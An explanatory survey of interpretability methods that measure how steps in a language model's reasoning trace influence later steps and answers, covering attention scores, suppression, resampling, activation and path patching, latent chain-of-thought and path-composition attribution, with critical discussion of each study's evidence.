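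*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on making a model's traces harder for others to train on, uses receiver heads to choose thought anchors in traces from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation. Many of the selected sentences are again about planning or self-reflection. This extends the pattern to another model, but it isn't separate evidence that these sentences influence the reasoning, because the paper identifies influential sentences by the attention score itself.

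Bogdan and colleagues calculated how much each step affects distant later steps under resampling, ignoring the sign of the effect, and compared the ranking across all steps with that of the receiver-head scores. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, averaged 0.22 and was positive in 18 of 20 traces. If both measures had roughly bell-shaped distributions, a step in the top half on one would be in the top half on the other about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The researchers describe the correlation as weak to moderate but consistent, and recommend the attention score mainly because it takes little compute, since running the model already produces the weights.

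To test whether receiver heads affect performance, the researchers switched some of them off and had the model attempt 32 MATH problems 16 times each. They counted an attempt as wrong if the model gave no answer within 16,384 tokens. For comparison, they switched off the same number of other heads in the same layers. With all heads working, accuracy was 64.1 per cent.

| Heads switched off | Receiver heads | Other heads |
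|---|---|---|
| 256 (13% of all heads) | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 (27% of all heads) | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Removing 128 heads of either kind had no significant effect. When 512 were removed, the gap of nearly 10 points was significant (p = 0.02) and remained so when unfinished attempts were excluded. The 512 receiver heads included most of the heads in some late layers, so the researchers filled the comparison group with the lowest-kurtosis heads, some of which were also in the receiver group.

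This is causal evidence that heads with high kurtosis contribute more to solving these problems than other heads in the same layers, but it provides little evidence about the scores of individual steps. The significant result required removing 512 heads, 32 times as many as the 16 used to compare sentence types. The authors suggest that so many removals are necessary because a long trace gives the model many opportunities to correct errors. Removing other heads also causes most of the loss, and a head might matter because of information it takes from nearby text, which the vertical-attention score excludes.

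An informal follow-up experiment removed receiver heads and measured how the counterfactual importance of different kinds of sentence changed. On a single mathematics problem, planning sentences became about twice as important, and computation sentences became less important. Removing random heads also made planning sentences more important, while the importance of all other kinds fell to around zero. Differences of this size could easily be noise, because the experiment used only 12 rollouts, which left few dissimilar replacements for each sentence.

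### Blocking attention to a step

For attention suppression, the researchers block attention to one step in every layer and head during replay. At each later position, the model now gives somewhat different probabilities for the next token. With D as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities with and without suppression, the effect of step i on step j is

$$\text{effect}(s_i \to s_j) = \frac{1}{|s_j|} \sum_{t \in s_j} \log D_t$$

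Each replay fills a whole column of the influence matrix, so a trace of 144 steps takes about 144 replays and one unaltered run. Because the divergence compares probabilities for the entire vocabulary, the score also reflects changes among words the model did not write, which a score based only on the tokens in the trace would miss.

Taking the logarithm before averaging can give a step that slightly changes every token a higher score than one that greatly changes a single token. Suppose that suppressing s4 in the pen problem gives divergences of 0.01, 0.01, 1, 0.001 and 0.001 for the five tokens of "now multiply 31 by 2", so only "31" changes much. Suppose also that suppressing s2 gives 0.02 for each token. The ordinary averages are 0.20 for s4 and 0.02 for s2. With logarithms, the average for s4 corresponds to a divergence of 0.01, while s2 stays at 0.02 and scores higher. Logarithms keep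 a few extreme tokens from dominating the matrix, but in mathematics the dependence of one step on another may be concentrated in such a token.

The scores include influence relayed through the steps in between as well as direct influence, although Bogdan and colleagues call the results direct effects. When s1 is blocked, for example, the model recomputes the hidden states of s4 without information from s1, and the tokens of s5 then attend to those altered states. To measure only direct influence, a researcher would have to block the tokens of s5 from attending to s1 and keep the hidden states of the steps in between unchanged. That requires a separate calculation for every pair of steps instead of one replay per step.

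The paper lists two assumptions behind the method. Next-token probabilities must capture what a sentence means, and blocking must not make the model behave unnaturally. The second assumption may well fail, because masks in transformers normally act before the weights are scaled to sum to 1, so the blocked share goes to the remaining positions. If a head gave 80 per cent of its weight to the blocked step, its weight on every other position would become five times as large. The paper acknowledges that blocking makes the model process inputs unlike those it was trained on.

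For this reason they check the suppression matrix against the resampling matrix, which needs neither assumption. The rank correlation between the two was positive in 19 of 20 traces and averaged 0.20, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.12 to 0.27. For pairs fewer than five sentences apart, it averaged 0.34. The authors think the methods agree better at short range because resampling also includes indirect effects through newly written text, which build up with distance. Some of the agreement could also come from distance itself, since the two measures will correlate to some extent if both fall as steps get further apart, even within a range of four sentences.

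They consider these correlations substantial, given that the two methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. Noise lowers a correlation, so the true agreement is probably higher than 0.20. But ranking pairs by suppression still poorly predicts their ranking by resampling in any one trace. Suppression and receiver-head scores, which both come from replay, agree no better, with an average rank correlation of 0.19.

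In the abstract of a revised version of the paper, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues add that links between sentences can help predict how difficult a problem is and how far questions in different fields involve sequential or more diffuse reasoning. These predictions depend on patterns across many pairs of sentences, so errors in individual scores matter less than they do when explaining a single trace.

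### A case study in base 16

The authors apply all three methods to one correct trace. The question is how many binary digits, or bits, the base-16 number 66666 has. Every base-16 digit corresponds to four bits, which suggests 5 × 4 = 20. But 6 is 0110 in binary, and the zero at the front of the whole number doesn't count, so the answer is 19. The trace starts with the wrong answer and finds the right one by a longer route. These sentences matter most for the analysis:

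| Sentence | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| 12 | It should check the 20-bit answer, perhaps for a leading zero |
| 13 | It could convert the number to decimal and count the bits from there |
| 32 | The decimal value is 419,430 |
| 43 | By this method, the answer is 19 bits |
| 46 | It should check its calculations again |
| 59 | The decimal value seems correct |
| 65 | It asks why there is a difference |
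| 66 | Perhaps leading zeros are not counted |

Resampling points to sentence 13, where the share of rollouts that reach the correct answer rises sharply after falling steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. Forcing the model to answer immediately misses this, because at that point the model has only proposed converting to decimal and hasn't done it. Of the five alternatives to sentence 13 printed in the paper, all written by the model, two led to the correct answer, and one of those also proposed converting to decimal. One of the three that failed began with the binary form of the first digit, 0110.

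Steps that start a computation or state an important result receive peaks of attention from the receiver heads, and the paper uses these peaks to divide the trace into stages: setting up the decimal conversion, carrying it out, finding the number of bits, noticing the conflict with 20, and checking both calculations. These divisions make a long trace easier to follow. A reader could probably draw similar boundaries from the text alone, but the paper doesn't compare the two methods.

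The suppression matrix, which shows which steps are linked, has local peaks from step 12 to 43, from 43 to 65 and from 12 to 66. The authors interpret these as a pattern of self-correction in which the model questions its first answer, finds a second that conflicts with it, and looks for an explanation. There are also peaks from 32 to 46 and from 32 to 59, where the model decides to check the decimal value and then confirms it.

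The link from sentence 12 to sentence 66, for example, can be interpreted in more than one way. Suppression also measures influence relayed through other sentences, so the effect could pass through the hidden states of 43 or 65. The matrix would then show one chain of steps rather than a chain and a separate long-range link. Sentences 12 and 66 also both mention leading zeros, so part of the effect may be that the model predicts these words more easily when it can attend to an earlier copy. The answer is also not settled at 66. The model returns to 20 bits two sentences later, and sentence 71 is a question about which answer is correct. The rollouts all end in the right answer only after sentence 73.

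None of the suppression links listed in the paper begins at sentence 13, which has the highest counterfactual importance. Sentence 13 matters because it led the model to write the conversion. Replay keeps the conversion in the text even when later steps can't attend to sentence 13.

### Court cases

JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz tested the same methods outside mathematics, in a five-day project for the ARENA training programme. They used Claude 4.5 Opus to write 92 short criminal cases, then asked distilled DeepSeek models to reason about each one and give a verdict of guilty or innocent. They focused on 18 ambiguous cases, in which each verdict came up at least three times in ten attempts.

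Resampling again showed that a few sentences mattered much more than others. In a 70-billion-parameter model, with 100 rollouts, most of these sentences recalled facts of the case. Planning and managing uncertainty were less prominent than in mathematics. The researchers suggest that a verdict depends on weighing many facts, whereas a mathematics problem requires a sequence of planned steps. If so, the importance of planning sentences in *Thought Anchors* may have more to do with mathematics than with reasoning models in general.

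A sentence's average attention correlated only weakly with its causal importance (0.23). Recent sentences received high attention whether or not they mattered, and most of the important sentences received less than average. The sentence that gave the verdict didn't consistently attend to the important ones either. The similar correlation of 0.22 from mathematics came from a different test. JeaniceK and colleagues averaged attention over the whole trace instead of selecting receiver heads and leaving out close pairs, and they compared it with the effect on the verdict instead of on later sentences. Their result is mainly evidence against using plain average attention. They also point out that averaging over all the tokens in a sentence may hide attention to the few words that express a legal claim.

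They found receiver heads in the 8-billion-parameter model, mostly in layers 19 to 31, and call this consistent with the original study. Bogdan and colleagues had seen a trend towards later layers in the 14-billion-parameter model, but not in the 8-billion-parameter one. The different subject matter or the small number of traces might explain the discrepancy.

To measure links between steps, JeaniceK and colleagues deleted each sentence from the trace and measured the effect on the probabilities of later tokens. They say this differs from suppression only in the position numbers of the tokens that follow. But deletion also removes the sentence's last position, where a transformer predicts the first token of the next sentence, while suppression keeps it. Deletion may therefore exaggerate how much a sentence depends on the one just before it.

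Dependencies between neighbouring sentences were by far the strongest, but some long-range links also stood out. In a drug case, sentence 3 had a notable effect on sentence 19. Both begin with "The prosecution says" and mention a legal threshold for the amount of cocaine. The researchers suspect the link comes from induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current words and make whatever followed them more likely to come next. The effect of one sentence on the other is real, but it may only reflect repeated wording.

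They also deleted sentences from the indictment to see which parts of the reasoning depended on each piece of evidence. The most affected sentences repeated the deleted fact, usually early in the trace. Later sentences that seemed to depend on the fact turned out to repeat it too. They say that finding out what the model infers from a piece of evidence would probably require masking the fact and all its restatements together, which they had no time to try.

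## Replacing a step's hidden states

Activation patching leaves a step in place but changes its hidden states, whereas blocking or deleting the step shows how the model behaves without it. The researcher saves hidden states from one run of the model, writes them over the hidden states at matching positions in a second run, and observes what changes in that second run.

### How a patch works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the later steps of the pen problem use the "36" in s1. The clean run is the original problem and trace, which ends in 62. For the counterfactual run, the researcher changes the question to 4 boxes, so that the model writes "4 boxes of 12 make 48" and, if it makes no mistakes, ends in (48 − 5) × 2 = 86. The researcher saves one layer's hidden states at "48". The model then processes the clean problem and trace again up to the end of s1, and the researcher replaces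 that layer's hidden states at "36" with the saved ones, leaving the text unchanged.

The researcher can then keep the later steps fixed, as in replay, or let the model rewrite them. If the steps are fixed, the researcher measures how probabilities change in s4, where "36" should become less likely and "48" more likely. Letting the model rewrite the steps makes the sampling route available too. The model can then carry the changed number through the subtraction and the multiplication, and the researcher looks at the final answer.

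The layer matters because a patch affects only the layers above it. Replacing the output of layer 8 changes the keys and values that later tokens can attend to at that position from layer 9 on, but the keys and values up to layer 8 still come from "36". A patch in the first few layers is therefore close to replacing the word itself, but one near the top changes almost nothing that later tokens can attend to.

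A researcher can also patch in the opposite direction, putting clean states into a run with a corrupted problem and measuring how much of the correct behaviour returns.

### A drop in accuracy and a flip to a predicted answer

If a patch at s1 makes the model give a wrong answer, the position matters to the calculation, but this doesn't show that the model took the number 36 from s1. The replacement vector may be unlike anything the upper layers normally receive, and random noise might have done the same damage.

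The flip-to-target test is stricter because the counterfactual run fixes the expected answer in advance. If the patched run ends in 86, the model most likely read 48 at s1 and calculated with it. An answer of 71 would count as disruption.

The result is harder to interpret when the answer doesn't flip. The answer may stay at 62 because the model never uses s1, or because it recomputes 36 from the question, which still contains "3 boxes". The model may also read "36" from the layers below the patch.

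### Lookup chains of two to six hops

*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) applies the flip-to-target test to steps that the model itself wrote. Each of the paper's 250 problems lists facts of the form "The r of X is Y" about made-up names that the model cannot know from training. The task is to follow a chain of two to six of these facts, called hops. The model writes one name per numbered step and then the answer.

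In an invented example, the clean prompt states that Torvik's mentor is Palune, Palune's tutor is Grenso and Mirdel's tutor is Oskane. The model has to name the tutor of Torvik's mentor. The counterfactual prompt changes only Torvik's mentor, from Palune to Mirdel. If researchers replace the hidden states of "Palune" in the first step with those of "Mirdel", the answer should change from Grenso to Oskane, because the clean prompt contains the fact about Mirdel's tutor.

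The researchers built such a counterfactual for each of the 1,000 steps. They used only runs with a correct answer in the required format, which left 224 of the 250 problems for Qwen3-4B and 120 for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. After each patch, the model continued from the end of the step with greedy decoding. For Qwen3-4B, the results were:

| Intervention | Answers that flip to the predicted target |
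|---|---|
| Patch the step at layer 4 | 78.3% |
| Patch the step at layer 8 | 76.9% |
| Patch a random position instead | 11.3% |
| Patch the fact in the prompt | 83% |
| Patch after the model has answered | 0% |
| Edit the name in the written step | 88.2% |

After a step patch, the model gave an answer other than the original or the target in at most 19 per cent of cases. As a further control, the researchers patched in names that came from other problems and did not appear in the prompt. The model answered with one of these names in only 1 to 15 per cent of cases, so it doesn't usually just repeat whatever name the patch contains.

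These results are good evidence that Qwen3-4B uses the names it has written. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane treat the prompt-fact patch as a ceiling and say that step patches reach about 96 per cent of it, although 76.9 divided by 83 is about 93 per cent. The step-patch rate also includes the last step of each chain, where the model only has to copy the name into the answer line. Such steps make up half of the steps in two-hop problems and a sixth in six-hop problems.

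The effect disappears by layer 20 of 36 in the larger model and by layers 12 to 16 of 28 in the smaller one. This suggests that later tokens read the name from keys and values in roughly the lower half of the network. A patch at layer 20 cannot change keys and values computed in earlier layers.

Qwen3-4B's flip rate stays between 75 and 79 per cent at every chain length. Qwen3-1.7B's rate reaches 54.8 per cent at its best middle layer and falls from 68.4 per cent at two hops to 29.7 per cent at six. The researchers conclude that the weaker model's written steps become narration as problems get harder.

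Another possible explanation is that a weak model makes more mistakes on a long chain. To reach the predicted answer, the model must complete all the remaining lookups correctly after the patch. If it uses the patched name but gets a later lookup wrong, the test records a failure. The text-editing results suggest that this happens often. They are 9 to 19 points higher than the patching results for this model, so they must also fall by more than 25 points between two hops and six, even though the edited text states the new name outright.

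### Do text edits overstate the use of a step?

Many earlier studies of written reasoning edit the text instead of the activations. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane did this on the same problems by replacing the name in a step, cutting the trace off there and letting the model continue. On the steps tested both ways, 111 answers flipped only after the edit and 14 only after the patch at layer 8, a net difference of 11.4 percentage points. They conclude that text editing overstates how much the answer depends on the stated step, because after an edit the model may just be re-reading its altered transcript.

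But a written step affects what follows partly because the model re-reads the transcript. If the model reads the edited name and therefore gives the predicted answer, it has used the step's content.

The edit is also the more complete intervention. Both tests keep the text before the name and let the model write everything after the step, so they differ only in the hidden states at the name. An edit changes these states at every layer, but a patch at layer 8 leaves the keys and values of the layers up to 8 unchanged. When the two names have different numbers of tokens, the patch also cuts off part of the longer one. The patched states come from a prompt with a different fact, while the model computes the edited name's states from the clean prompt. Any of these differences could make a patch fail even if the model relies on the step.

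The result of patching the prompt fact supports the same conclusion. This patch was supposed to set the ceiling, but its rate of 83 per cent is lower than the rate for text editing. The prompt is the model's only source for that link in the chain, so replacing the fact completely should redirect nearly every answer the model can work out. Some of the remaining 17 per cent will be failed lookups, but some are probably patches that did not replace enough.

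The lower layers' contribution is uncertain. Moving the patch from layer 8 down to layer 4 raises the rate by only 1.4 points, so the keys and values between those layers explain little of the gap. The rest may come from the lowest layers, the misaligned names or the different prompt. Patching every layer at once would separate the effect of the lowest layers from that of the names and prompt.

The gap between the tests is 20.2 points at two hops and 6.6 at six, which Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane take as a warning that text editing misleads most where the model does best. The patching rate hardly changes with chain length, so the gap shrinks because text edits succeed less often on longer chains. The last step also makes up a larger share of a short chain, which could play a part. If copying a name into the answer line relies on lower layers more than looking up another fact does, a patch at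 layer 8 would fail more often in short chains. Separate results for each step would test this, but the researchers report results only by chain length.

The preprint is short and covers two small models from one family on one synthetic task. Its evidence is stronger for the claim that written steps can carry specific content to the answer than for the claim that text edits exaggerate this effect. The rates could also be much lower on tasks that a model can solve without its written steps.

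### Patching attention heads across a whole trace

A patch to a hidden state replaces everything the model has stored at that position up to that layer. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) instead replace the outputs of individual attention heads to find out which ones carry information from the trace to the answer (*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*). They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, which is not a reasoning model, on 32 short arithmetic word problems.

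In the clean run, the prompt contains a worked example with reasoning, and the model writes its own reasoning trace. In the direct-answer run, the example gives only an answer, so the model does the same. Both runs use the phrase "The answer is", so the researchers can compare them at a common position. They take a head's output at one token of the trace and insert it at the position after this phrase in the direct-answer run. They repeat this for every token and head, which takes about 30 seconds per token on one GPU.

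No head had much effect when patched alone, so the researchers grouped the trace tokens by part of speech, chose the three most effective heads for each group, and patched all the chosen heads together. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 0.693, to measure how far the next-token probabilities were from those of the clean run. Patching lowered the average divergence from 0.387 to 0.242. The results varied widely between problems. After patching, the divergence was 0.002 on one problem and 0.63 on another.

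Their other measure uses the margin M, the gap in logits between the correct token and its strongest rival:

$$\text{MRR} = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{direct}}}{M_{\text{trace}} - M_{\text{direct}}}$$

A value of 1 means the patch restores the full margin of the run with a trace, and 0 means it restores none of it. The average was 0.178 with heads chosen by this measure.

When the researchers took the activations from the trace of a different problem, the divergence still fell to 0.259, a drop 88 per cent as large as the one from the problem's own trace. Dura and colleagues see this as a sign that reasoning support transfers between problems. But the other trace contains the wrong quantities, so much of the effect could also come from something simpler, such as a signal that a number should come next. A flip-to-target experiment would test whether the other problem's answer became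 more likely.

The researchers chose the heads by their effect on the same problems they used to measure the result, which favours the method. Random activations, with heads chosen in a similar way, did not produce the improvement.

Switching off the chosen heads while the model wrote its trace reduced accuracy from 65.6 per cent to zero. Accuracy was 37.5 per cent with the same number of random heads switched off. But switching off heads chosen for their response to random activations reduced it to 12.5 per cent, so part of the loss may come from heads that are sensitive to any disturbance. Some failures also had little to do with reasoning, such as leaving out the answer phrase or mixing in material from the worked example.

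The method measures influence from the trace to the answer, so it doesn't give an influence matrix. It also groups tokens by grammar rather than by step, so a number in the first step and a number in the last step belong to the same group.

### Path patching between heads

Path patching traces an effect from one component of the model to another. *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) applies it to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4 on deductive problems. Each problem lists facts such as "V is true" and rules such as "If V then F". The prompt includes several solved examples, from which the model learns a fixed notation for its reasoning trace. Each line of the trace contains the known facts, the one or two chosen as premises, the chosen rule and the conclusion that follows.

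The researchers first looked for tokens that the models gave a probability below 0.8. Most of these came where the models had to pick a premise, decide whether to add another, or choose which rule to apply. The researchers then made corrupted versions of the problems, changing a fact, a rule or the search order in the solved examples so that a different choice became correct.

To find the heads behind each decision, they inserted one head's output from the clean run into the corrupted run and measured how much more likely the original choice t* became:

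$$\text{AIE}_h = \text{mean}\big[P(t^* \mid \text{corrupted},\ h \text{ from clean}) - P(t^* \mid \text{corrupted})\big]$$

Each corruption replaces one correct choice with another, so the average indirect effect (AIE) is closer to a flip-to-target test than to a drop in accuracy. However, it measures a shift in probability rather than a change in output.

Patching at the altered fact or rule identifies heads that read it, and patching at the token just before the decision identifies heads that help make the choice. In all four models, the reading heads were in earlier layers than the decision heads. A single head in the Llama model affected the choice of rule by more than 30 percentage points, and the strongest heads in the Qwen models affected it by more than 12.

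Path patching then measures how far one of these heads, a, affects the decision through another head, b, in a higher layer. The researchers run the clean problem with a's output replaced by its corrupted version and record the output that b now produces. They run the clean problem again, replace only b's output with the recorded one, and measure the change in the probability of the correct choice:

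$$S_{a \to b} = \text{mean}\big[P(t^* \mid \text{clean},\ b \leftarrow \tilde{b}) - P(t^* \mid \text{clean})\big]$$

Here b̃ is the recorded output. If a normally supports the correct choice through b, the score is negative. As Nguyen and colleagues describe the procedure, other heads can respond to the change in a during the first of these runs, so the score would include influence that reaches b through heads between a and b.

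In the Llama model, for example, heads in layers 11 and 12 pass information about a rule's conditions to a head in layer 19. Some heads take part in several decisions. The researchers interpret the strongest paths as a network in which lower layers find the relevant facts and rules and higher layers combine them to choose the next move.

To check that the heads matter, the researchers switched off about 3 per cent of all heads, chosen by AIE. On the synthetic problems, the share of correct reasoning steps fell almost to zero in all four models, from about 65 per cent for Qwen3-8B and 50 per cent for the Llama model. Switching off the same share of random heads did much less damage. Performance also dropped on two established logic benchmarks. Phi-4 fell to 44.6 per cent on the one with two possible answers and 29.2 per cent on the one with three, both slightly worse than guessing. Switching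 off the chosen heads also lowered scores on a general-knowledge test more than switching off random heads did, so the chosen heads are not used only for deduction.

Most of the corruptions are in the prompt, so the paths mainly show how facts and rules affect a decision in the trace, not how one written step affects another. A researcher could corrupt a written step instead, but testing every pair of heads for every pair of steps would take far too much compute. The model that Bogdan and colleagues studied has 1,920 heads, which form about 1.8 million pairs where the two heads are in different layers. To limit the number of pairs, Nguyen and colleagues test only the heads with the highest AIE.

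### Influence matrices for written and latent steps

Some models reason without writing down every step. They feed a hidden state back in as the next input instead of choosing a word, and each such pass is a latent step. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) build influence matrices for these models and for models that write their steps. They train versions of GPT-2, a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 to reason in each way, using two latent reasoning methods, Coconut and CODI.

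They set the state of step t to zero and ask what the model would answer if it stopped at a later step s. The influence score is the average shift in its probabilities over the L tokens of the correct answer:

$$W_{t,s} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{u=1}^{L} D_{KL}\big[\,p^{(s)}_{\text{original}}(\cdot \mid a_{<u})\;\|\;p^{(s)}_{\text{zeroed}}(\cdot \mid a_{<u})\,\big]$$

where a is the correct answer, followed token by token. An entry in this matrix therefore measures an effect on the answer available at step s, not on the content or wording of step s.

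The matrices cover up to six steps. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, neighbouring steps account for at least 60 per cent of the total influence in every model that writes its steps. If all 15 pairs of steps had equal influence, the five neighbouring pairs would account for 33 per cent. Latent steps have more long-range influence, and in Coconut models the strongest link from an early step often goes directly to the last step. These percentages use the full matrices, whereas the published graphs show only the links kept by a pruning rule.

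For written steps, Li and colleagues take the last layer's hidden state at the step's final token. In a latent-reasoning model, this vector becomes the next input, so setting it to zero affects everything that follows. In an ordinary transformer, it only determines the probabilities for the next token, and later positions don't use it. Zeroing it can therefore change later written steps only if the model generates new text or receives the zeroed state as an input. Li and colleagues don't explain which of these happens. The difference between written and latent steps may partly reflect how the zeroed state is used.

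In several models, zeroing a single latent step changed the final answer on roughly 10 to 20 per cent of GSM8K problems, or more. On a set of common-sense questions, it changed mostly below 10 per cent of answers. The researchers also tried average states and random noise in one CODI model and found similar patterns across steps, but they checked only the final answers, not the matrices. These replacements show which steps the model is sensitive to, but they can't show what a step contains because none of them carries a known alternative value.

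Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, use replacement hidden states whose content is known. They trained a three-layer CODI model to calculate with numbers from 0 to 49. The model multiplies the first two inputs and adds 1 to get an intermediate value, then multiplies that value by the third input and adds 1 again. Each time, it keeps only the remainder after division by 50. The model has six latent steps between the question and the answer.

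They corrupted the second input and then restored hidden states from the clean run, one position at a time. Restoring the state at the marker that opens the latent steps recovered all the lost accuracy when they patched after the second layer. Recovery was around 80 per cent at the first latent step, around 70 per cent at the second in the earlier layers, and zero from the third onwards. They also patched in states from a problem with the same third input but a different intermediate value. This flipped the model's predictions at the same early positions and had little effect at later ones.

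The researchers could read the intermediate value from the hidden states at all six latent steps. In another experiment, they blocked the answer position from attending to the latent steps and the markers around them, and accuracy fell to 3.8 per cent. Unblocking any one of the first four latent steps restored most of the lost accuracy. The third and fourth steps can therefore supply the value on their own, even though patching them has no effect while the corrupted value remains available at the first two.

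## Tracing influence through intermediate steps

In the influence matrix for the pen problem, s1 accounts for only 10 per cent of the measured influence on s5, although s5 depends on the result of s1 through s4. A score for a single pair of steps can miss this indirect dependence, either because the measure covers only direct influence, as attention weights do, or because s4 already contains everything that s5 needs. Several methods therefore multiply the scores along each chain of steps and add up the results.

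### Adding up the paths

One path from s1 to s5 runs through s4. The share of influence on s4 that comes from s1 is 0.50, and the share on s5 that comes from s4 is 0.70, so this path contributes 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.35, more than three times the direct score. Eight paths lead from s1 to s5:

| Steps in between | Number of paths | Sum of their products |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.100 |
| One | 3 | 0.520 |
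| Two | 3 | 0.331 |
| Three | 1 | 0.049 |

Together they add up to 1.00. Matrix multiplication does the same sum for every pair at once. If W is the influence matrix, W² holds the totals for all paths with one step in between, W³ those for paths with two, and so on. Total influence is

$$T = W + W^2 + W^3 + \dots = (I - W)^{-1} - I$$

where I is the identity matrix. The series ends by itself because no step can influence an earlier one. In a trace of n steps, no path has more than n − 1 links, so Wⁿ is zero. Multiplying (I − W) by I + W + … + Wⁿ⁻¹ then leaves only I, which gives the formula on the right. The formula saves a great deal of work, since each extra step doubles the number of paths from the first step to the last. A trace of 144 steps has 2¹⁴² of them, a number with 43 digits.

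For s5, the totals are 0.70 from s4, 0.395 from s3, 0.234 from s2 and 1.00 from s1. Step s1 ranked third on direct scores but ranks first on totals.

Multiplying shares assumes that each step passes on influence from earlier steps in the same proportions it received it. Suppose s4 takes only some wording from s2, and s5 takes only the number 31 from s4. Nothing from s2 reaches s5 along this path, but the calculation still assigns s2 a share of 0.15 × 0.70 = 0.105, nearly half of s2's total.

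### What the shares decide in advance

The total influence of s1 would be 1.00 whatever the other numbers were, so it gives little information about the model. A step's total influence is the probability that a walk backwards from s5 passes through it, if the walk chooses each predecessor with a probability equal to its share. Every row adds up to 1, so the walk can stop only at a step with no predecessors, and s1 is the only such step.

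Other early steps benefit too. If each step divided its influence equally among its predecessors, the direct scores would not show which steps matter. But the total influence of step j on any later step would still be 1/j, which is 1 for the first step, 0.5 for the second and 0.01 for the hundredth. A ranking by total influence therefore reflects the scaling of the rows as well as the model's behaviour.

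Adding the question to the matrix gives the walk somewhere else to end. Suppose the question accounts for all the influence on s1, 60 per cent of that on s2, 90 per cent of that on s3 and 10 per cent of that on s4 and s5, and the other shares shrink in proportion. The scores for influence on s5 become:

| Source | Original direct score | Total without the question | Total with the question |
|---|---|---|---|
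| s4 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| s3 | 0.15 | 0.395 | 0.33 |
| s2 | 0.05 | 0.234 | 0.14 |
| s1 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Question | – | – | 1.00 |

The total for s1 now depends on how often paths pass through it, and s4 ranks above it. The question now has the guaranteed total of 1.00. Splitting the question into sentences would divide that total among them, which is useful for finding which parts of a prompt an answer depends on. The bias towards early steps also shrinks. With a question of three sentences and equal shares throughout, the first step's total would be 0.25 instead of 1.

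### Paths that count twice

The formula requires scores that measure only direct influence. Gradient and attention-suppression scores also include influence relayed through intermediate steps, so composing them can count the same path more than once.

Suppose s1 affects s5 only through s4, with strengths of 0.50 and 0.70. A measure that includes relayed influence already gives the pair a score of 0.35, and composition adds another 0.35. In general, if D holds the direct scores and influence multiplies along paths, a measure with full relay yields D + D² + D³ and so on. Composing that matrix gives

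$$D + 2D^2 + 4D^3 + 8D^4 + \dots$$

so a path with four links counts eight times. Converting rows to shares keeps the totals at or below 1 but does not remove the error. In this small case, s4 would get 0.67 of the direct influence on s5, when its correct share is 1.

One argument for still composing such scores is that replay leaves out the sampling route, through which s1 made the model more likely to write s4. Multiplying the effect of s1 on the probability of s4 by the effect of s4 on s5 gives a rough substitute for this missing influence. It is rough because the first factor concerns how likely s4 was, while the second concerns what happens to s5 when s4 changes. Resampling would measure the route without this mismatch.

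### CAGE

In December 2025, Walker and Ewetz published CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations), a method that uses path composition to find the prompt sentences that an output depends on. It can use scores from any attribution method, which they call the base attribution. The scores go in a table with a row for each generated sentence and a column for each sentence of the prompt and each sentence the model has already written.

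CAGE sets negative scores to zero and divides each row by its total. It then calculates total influence with the formula above, adds up the rows of the sentences the user wants explained, and reports the columns for the prompt. Walker and Ewetz compare this with row attribution, which uses the same base scores but keeps only the direct scores from the prompt to the explained sentences.

They tested Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. In their deletion test, they replace prompt sentences with end-of-text tokens, starting with the highest score, and track the probability of the original output. The area under the resulting curve is called RISE, and a lower value means that the ranking found influential sentences sooner. On MorehopQA, a set of questions that require several facts from a long text, Qwen 3 8B gave these values:

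| Base attribution | How it scores a sentence | Row attribution | CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Averages gradients between a baseline and the real input | 0.395 | 0.361 |
| Attention × integrated gradients | Multiplies that score by attention weights | 0.383 | 0.369 |
| Perturbation | Replaces the sentence and records the drop in log probability | 0.305 | 0.230 |
| ReAGent | Replaces it with text from another language model | 0.307 | 0.233 |
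| Context length probing | Replaces it and records the change across the vocabulary | 0.249 | 0.236 |

CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons across three datasets, four models and two versions of the test, with average improvements of 11 to 16 per cent. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.185 against 0.184, and many comparisons share the same examples, so the 120 results are not independent. The choice of base attribution matters at least as much as the paths. In the table, context length probing without paths does better than integrated gradients with them.

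A separate test used simple arithmetic problems padded with copies of the sentence "Unrelated sentence." Walker and Ewetz measured the proportion of original sentences that received 0.5 to 1.5 times an equal share of the attribution. CAGE raised this proportion in 17 of 20 cases, by 40 per cent on average. For perturbation scores on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, it rose from 0.19 to 0.44, so more than half of the original sentences still fell outside the range. However, a problem may not depend equally on all its sentences.

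The base scores, which Walker and Ewetz describe as direct effects, also include relayed influence when they come from replacing a sentence or computing integrated gradients, so CAGE probably counts some paths twice. A simpler method could average each prompt sentence's base scores over all the generated sentences, without tracing paths. This would also give credit to prompt sentences that matter early in the output. Because the published comparisons don't include this method, they show that influence between generated sentences contains useful information, but not that multiplying shares is the right way to use it.

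The evidence for converting rows to shares is also mixed. On 100 MorehopQA examples with Qwen 3 8B, shares did better than unscaled positive scores when using perturbation, with a RISE of 0.186 against 0.212 (lower is better). With attention × integrated gradients, the unscaled version did slightly better, at 0.346 against 0.351. Both tests evaluate scores for the prompt, so they don't show whether the composed scores for the generated steps are accurate, which someone studying a reasoning trace would want to know.

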